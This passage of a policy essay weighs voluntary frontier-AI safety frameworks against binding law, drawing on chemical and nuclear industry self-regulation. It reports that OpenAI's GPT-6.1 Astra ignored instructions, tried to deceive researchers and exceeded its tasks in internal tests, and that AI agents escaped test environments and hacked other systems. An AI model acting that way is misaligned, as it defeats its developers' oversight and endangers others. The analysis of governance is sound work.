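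Smaller changes followed the same pattern. Anthropic (2026) admits in its public log of revisions that it once finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter safeguards to a model, it exempted attacks by sophisticated insiders from its stricter security standard. Each change may have been sensible, but outsiders can't tell whether a change was well judged or just convenient when the company that benefits also makes the decision.

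Other promises became stricter, and most of these concern disclosure. Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months and requires outside review in some circumstances. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board, has been able to request such a review and has had to approve the reviewers. OpenAI added reports on its safeguards, and Google DeepMind added rules on manipulation and on models it uses internally. The leading companies have therefore promised to tell the public more while keeping more freedom to continue developing AI.

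### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI's conduct in the second half of 2026 is the main evidence that companies still show restraint. The company tightened security on its research systems in August, after an incident during its own testing and as its new model Astra approached the Critical level for hacking. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that it also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

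On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It was the first OpenAI model with this rating, which meant stronger safeguards before release.

This is roughly how a framework should work. The company tested the model, acknowledged the result and added safeguards before selling it. But at the same time it was rewriting the framework, because it considered it outdated. Nobody can say whether the new rules are stricter without knowing how they will apply to the next model like Astra.

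Four weeks later OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's account of internal tests in which the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend.

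OpenAI cancelled the launch it had planned for October, though it expected the model to work much better without human help. As far as the published accounts show, no law required the company to cancel.

The voluntary framework is not the only possible explanation for the delay, though. Customers don't want an assistant that lies and opens apps without permission, so a company with no safety policy might also have held GPT-6.1 Astra back. The framework's thresholds mostly concern what a model can do, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra failed on how it behaved. The delay was also short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to *AI #195*, a newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz. If the new model passed the tests its predecessor failed, a few weeks' wait was a good result, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do if the repair took a year.

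That November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described its approach at three stages. The company keeps models in closed environments during research, tests and monitors them while staff use them, and adds protection against misuse when the public gets access. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. The middle stage addresses a criticism in the July index, whose reviewers found that outside testing of OpenAI's models ended only after staff had been using them widely for some time.

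Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* had announced that four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would check the company's models and monitoring on site. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. It could become the closest thing in the industry to an independent audit, but its independence won't really be tested until an assessor wants to publish something that embarrasses OpenAI.

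### Where the law now applies

Companies can now be penalized for ignoring some of these promises, because the EU, California and New York have written safety frameworks into their rules, in different ways.

| Rule | What a company does with its framework | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Gives it to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
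| California's SB 53 | Publishes it | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publishes it | 72 hours |

In California and New York, a company that finds an imminent danger of death or serious injury has 24 hours to report it. These deadlines matter because companies' voluntary frameworks often did not require such reports. OpenAI, for example, told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body.

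The EU code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding. Companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that refuse have to show this in another way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. The code doesn't require companies to publish their frameworks, so Mistral may have one that the public can't see.

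The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The investigations may depend on whether the law covers such tests, because some lawyers told The Next Web in October that a research exemption applies to them. If the lawyers are right, the Act wouldn't cover one of the riskiest stages of development.

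Under California's law, by contrast, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. This is an unusual way to give voluntary promises legal force, and it favors vague wording, because "we may consider pausing" is much harder to violate than "we will pause." Stelling and colleagues add that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is also presumably small compared with the cost of OpenAI's extra monitoring, so a company that wanted to save money could break its promise and pay the fine.

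Companies have also started to separate what the law requires from what they promise voluntarily. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how it meets the rules in California and the EU. Its older Preparedness Framework remains in place and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. Separating the two makes it easier for a regulator to see what a company is legally committing to, but it may leave courts unable to enforce the more ambitious promises.

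The definition of an incident leaves another gap. California and New York count deception by a model to escape its developers' controls only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI would therefore probably not have to report what its researchers saw in GPT-6.1 Astra during internal testing.

The fastest intervention of 2026 used export controls rather than any of these laws. Within days of Anthropic releasing its Fable 5 model in June, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access on national security grounds, faster than any framework has stopped a model after release.

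New voluntary promises keep appearing. In September OpenAI said it would work with other developers on common standards "with or without government support", and on 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for them. The same day, the office of the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that the UK would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British AI law. Like the White House commitments, the compact would start with no way to check compliance unless governments agree on one.

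### How far did the promises reach?

Frontier developers did well on the first of the five levels used for courts, hospitals and police forces. Ten of the 16 original Seoul signatories published a text, and several of these frameworks are more specific than any of the sector charters.

The leading companies show clear change at the second level, the organisation itself. Anthropic's framework created a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions on training and release, and OpenAI's created the group that recommends safeguards. These roles exist because of the frameworks, so the changes are easier to attribute than those in police forces or hospitals. But eight of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored have no comparable risk officer, and OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety group. The third level, purchasing, barely applies to companies that sell AI rather than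 buy it.

The strongest evidence for the fourth level, a changed system, is Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it developed them to meet its own standard. The timing supports the company's account, because it applied the standard in May 2025, before the EU's rules for these models took effect. The extra safeguards for Astra also came after the framework's threshold, although by September 2026 OpenAI had regulators to consider as well.

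Outcomes are the hardest to judge, because the frameworks mainly aim to prevent disasters that have not happened. If nobody uses an AI model to make a biological weapon in the next five years, the filters may have worked, or nobody capable may have tried. Reports of near misses would be better evidence, and regulators should start to receive some under the new incident rules.

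## Do the conditions that make voluntary codes work hold for frontier AI?

Chemical companies and nuclear operators adopted voluntary safety codes decades before AI developers did, each after a disaster. The chemical code had mixed results, while the nuclear one seems to have worked well. The differences between them suggest which conditions a voluntary code needs to work, and frontier AI developers meet only some of them.

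### A code without penalties

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of the American public had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% ten years earlier. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that all its members had to adopt.

King and Lenox (2000) explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the code contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for emissions. A company had to run a programme for reducing waste, but it chose how much to reduce and assessed its own progress every year. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so.

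King and Lenox compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that American factories must report to the government. Their sample had 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated what a plant of each size and type would normally emit, and tracked how the emissions of each company's plants changed relative to that estimate.

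Members polluted more than similar companies when the programme began, and they improved no faster afterwards. In some models they improved more slowly, but that gap was no longer statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between companies. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so an association that looked only at its own members could have reported the programme as a success.

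King and Lenox suspect that some companies used membership as a "smoke screen", because outsiders found it harder to tell a poor performer from a good one once both had signed the same code. They also allow that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

The code seems to have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, produced an estimate less than a quarter as large. One plausible reason the code worked on accidents and not on pollution is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while its emissions harm the neighbours.

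From 2005 the association made members hire outside certifiers, which was close to the remedy King and Lenox had recommended. But Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants (*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*), and Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect on accidents (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*). A certifier could probably confirm that a plant had a pollution programme without learning whether pollution had fallen.

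Government inspection seems to matter more. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants that had committed to police their own compliance with clean air law. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of penalties. Plants with a poor record were less likely to follow through.

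### Inspectors from the industry

The nuclear code has stronger backing. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police safety at their own plants. According to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), INPO had no legal authority, but it evaluated each plant about every 17 months against standards above the legal minimum and relied on utilities to put pressure on each other.

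INPO also had the backing of the industry's insurer and its regulator. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that a plant owner must belong to INPO to buy a policy from the industry's mutual insurer, which its policyholders own, and that INPO's findings affect the premium. The regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can revoke a plant's licence. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, and in one case the NRC ordered the plant to shut down.

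Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, credits this system with transforming nuclear safety. But every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did. The NRC also regulated the same plants throughout. Even so, in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), the NRC's current chair says INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive" than the government's.

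This arrangement left the public less informed, because INPO keeps its reports secret. GAO found that in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the operators.

Taken together, these studies suggest five conditions for a voluntary code to work.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
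| A duty that someone can measure | Many required practices, no emissions targets | Performance objectives above the legal minimum |
| An inspector with access | None; companies assessed themselves | Evaluators visit every plant |
| A cost for breach | Expulsion, never used | Higher premiums, or no cover from the mutual insurer |
| A credible threat of law | General environmental law, with no regulator behind the code | A regulator that can close a plant |
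| Few members who share the damage from one failure | 130 to 160 members in an industry of about 1,500 companies | 26 utilities in 2011 |

Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* gives King's own list of conditions. Like this one, it includes outside pressure and impartial checks, and it adds a forum where members can revise the rules. Both lists are based on a small number of programmes, so they may miss something that matters for AI.

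### How frontier developers compare

Frontier developers have made a few promises that anyone can check. Because its policy set a deadline, Anthropic once had to admit that it had finished a round of tests three days late. The promises that matter most are harder to check. A company can't easily show that a model has crossed a danger threshold, and Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because its tests were ambiguous. King and Lenox could do their study only because the law made factories report their emissions in pounds, and AI has no comparable figure. The incident reports that developers must now file in the EU and California, and from January 2027 in New York, could become a crude substitute if regulators publish the totals.

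Inspectors' access to AI models started low but is improving. OpenAI has agreed to let four outside groups assess its models on site, and the European Commission can now evaluate models itself. But OpenAI invited its assessors and could presumably end the arrangement. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' joint safety body, has a very long way to go before it resembles INPO.

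*Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing AI systems while they are running, and ranks pure industry self-regulation last. Three of the mechanisms it considers can't work under self-regulation because they need a trusted outsider to vouch for the results. Self-regulation's one advantage is in keeping a model's written reasoning readable enough for people to monitor, presumably because developers control training. The ranking covers only self-regulation without independent certifiers, so companies could improve their position by creating them.

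Developers can now be fined in California for breaking their own frameworks and in the EU for breaching the AI Act. But they face nothing like the nuclear insurer's demand for inspections. Startups and established companies such as Munich Re have begun to insure AI products, but Trout notes that these policies cover only small and medium accidents.

Trout wants governments to require insurance against AI catastrophes, ideally from a mutual insurer owned jointly by the major developers. Joint ownership would give each developer a financial reason to inspect the others. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although it did not fund the article. One weakness of the proposal is the lack of data on AI catastrophes for setting premiums. Trout also acknowledges that the operators of Three Mile Island already had liability insurance, from an ordinary insurer, when the accident happened.

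The threat of law is real in Europe, where the Commission reportedly plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, but weaker in the United States. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it cited a political climate that had turned against regulation. Short and Toffel's results suggest that steady surveillance works better than an occasional threat. The NRC keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants, but no frontier developer is known to have a government inspector on site.

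Frontier AI developers are most like the nuclear industry in how few of them there are. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) counts only a handful of companies at the frontier. They probably also share a reputation. Trout points out that Three Mile Island hurt the whole American nuclear industry, and that Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years after the Fukushima accident. A comparable AI accident could turn the public against every developer.

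However, a shared risk doesn't give each company enough reason to be careful. Suppose five developers would each lose $10 billion if any one of them caused a disaster. One of them could cut its own chance of causing a disaster by one percentage point by testing for another month, but would lose $150 million in sales to faster rivals. The extra month is worth $100 million on average to that company, which is less than the sales it would lose, but $500 million to the five companies together and probably far more to the public. An electricity company whose customers can't leave might lose only $50 million from the same delay, so it would do the extra testing voluntarily.

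Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed this lack of competition among the reasons other industries would struggle to copy the institute. Nuclear utilities had also lived through one transforming accident, used nearly identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect. Frontier developers use broadly similar technology, but they compete hard, guard their methods and have had no accident comparable to Three Mile Island. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a body like INPO for oil companies, but it saw some of the same obstacles. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the commission noted that the oil industry had many more companies, more varied technology and executives worried about proprietary techniques.

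### What is different from courts, hospitals and police

Lessons from the sector charters may also not apply to frontier AI, because a different kind of organisation is making the promises. Those charters mostly concerned organisations that use AI, or suppliers that those organisations could refuse to pay. Eastmoor, the invented hospital, can turn down a sepsis alert. A frontier developer writes its own promise, builds the model, tests it and decides when to release it. Its customers can reject a bad product, but they have little reason to reject a good one that also makes hacking easier for other people.

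Frontier AI developers also face faster competition than hospitals do. Many English hospital trusts introduced chest-scan software more than a year late without losing patients to a rival. A developer that delays a model for a year may lose its place at the frontier, and this worry was behind Anthropic's decision on pausing.

Outsiders also see less of how frontier AI is used. Dutch auditors could examine police software that officers were already using, and ProPublica obtained court risk scores through a public records request. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) warns that frontier companies may use their best models internally for long periods to speed up their own research. The riskiest use of a model could therefore come before the public knows the model exists.

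The most serious difference is that a failure could be too large to learn from. Inspectors eventually found the swapped formulas in the Dutch probation score, and the service stopped using it. The chemical and nuclear industries wrote their codes after disasters they survived. A biological weapon made with an AI model's help could do irreversible damage before anyone corrected the safeguards. But developers may still learn from smaller failures first. OpenAI tightened the security of its research systems in 2026 after an incident during its own testing.

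The small number of frontier AI developers, however, favours voluntary action. England alone has 124 acute hospital trusts, and far fewer companies than that had published AI safety frameworks by 2025. If those companies agreed on a standard, it would cover most of the world's strongest models, though not those of developers that refused to join.

Frontier developers also know their technology, whereas in the American hospital survey a fifth of respondents couldn't say whether anyone had tested their predictive models for bias. A court that wants to follow its charter may have to hire someone who understands the software, while Anthropic and OpenAI already employ many of the people who invented the tests.

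Companies can also act before legislators do, as Anthropic did with its filters against biological weapons. But governments are slow mainly when they have to write a new law first. The US Commerce Department used existing export controls to act against Fable 5 within days.

### Voluntary frameworks or binding rules?

The best argument for voluntary frameworks is that nobody knows enough yet to write good detailed rules. A 2023 law that made quick tests of biological knowledge the standard would have been out of date by 2026, when Anthropic's models passed most of them. A company can rewrite its framework in weeks. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) adds that self-regulation can build what formal regulation will later need. The companies' safety frameworks have partly done this.

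King and Lenox report that some scholars also think codes can work without penalties, because companies embarrass their laggards, come to share values and copy each other's best practice. Frontier developers have copied each other's frameworks. But copying can also spread weaker promises, and the leading companies have since loosened theirs one after another.

Advocates of binding rules start from the companies' incentives. *From Principles to Rules* argues that if frontier AI harms people other than its buyers, developers will do less to prevent the harm than the public would want, and therefore need close oversight. It proposes that regulators make developers responsible for working out adequate safety practices, and learn from them in the process, instead of setting detailed rules straight away.

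The two sides are therefore closer than they sound, since even *Frontier AI Regulation* concludes that self-regulation alone will probably be insufficient. They still disagree about whether a legal duty should come before or after the companies have worked out the details. Supporters of waiting can point out that a badly enforced law achieves little, as happened with New York City's hiring law, and that Responsible Care's compulsory certificates had no measurable effect.

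The nuclear record favours putting the legal duty first. Nuclear plants already needed a government licence when utilities created INPO. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that Bill Reilly, co-chair of the oil spill commission, wanted any new industry body for drilling to come on top of strong federal regulation. INPO is therefore a better precedent for combining voluntary standards with law than for relying on the standards alone.

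INPO's position is now less secure. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors has joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Another, Oklo, which is backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, says it hopes to join. Several others think it is too early to commit or haven't said whether they will join. Meanwhile the NRC plans to inspect power plants less often, and its chair justifies this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If the regulator steps back because the voluntary system has worked, newcomers will have less reason to join it.
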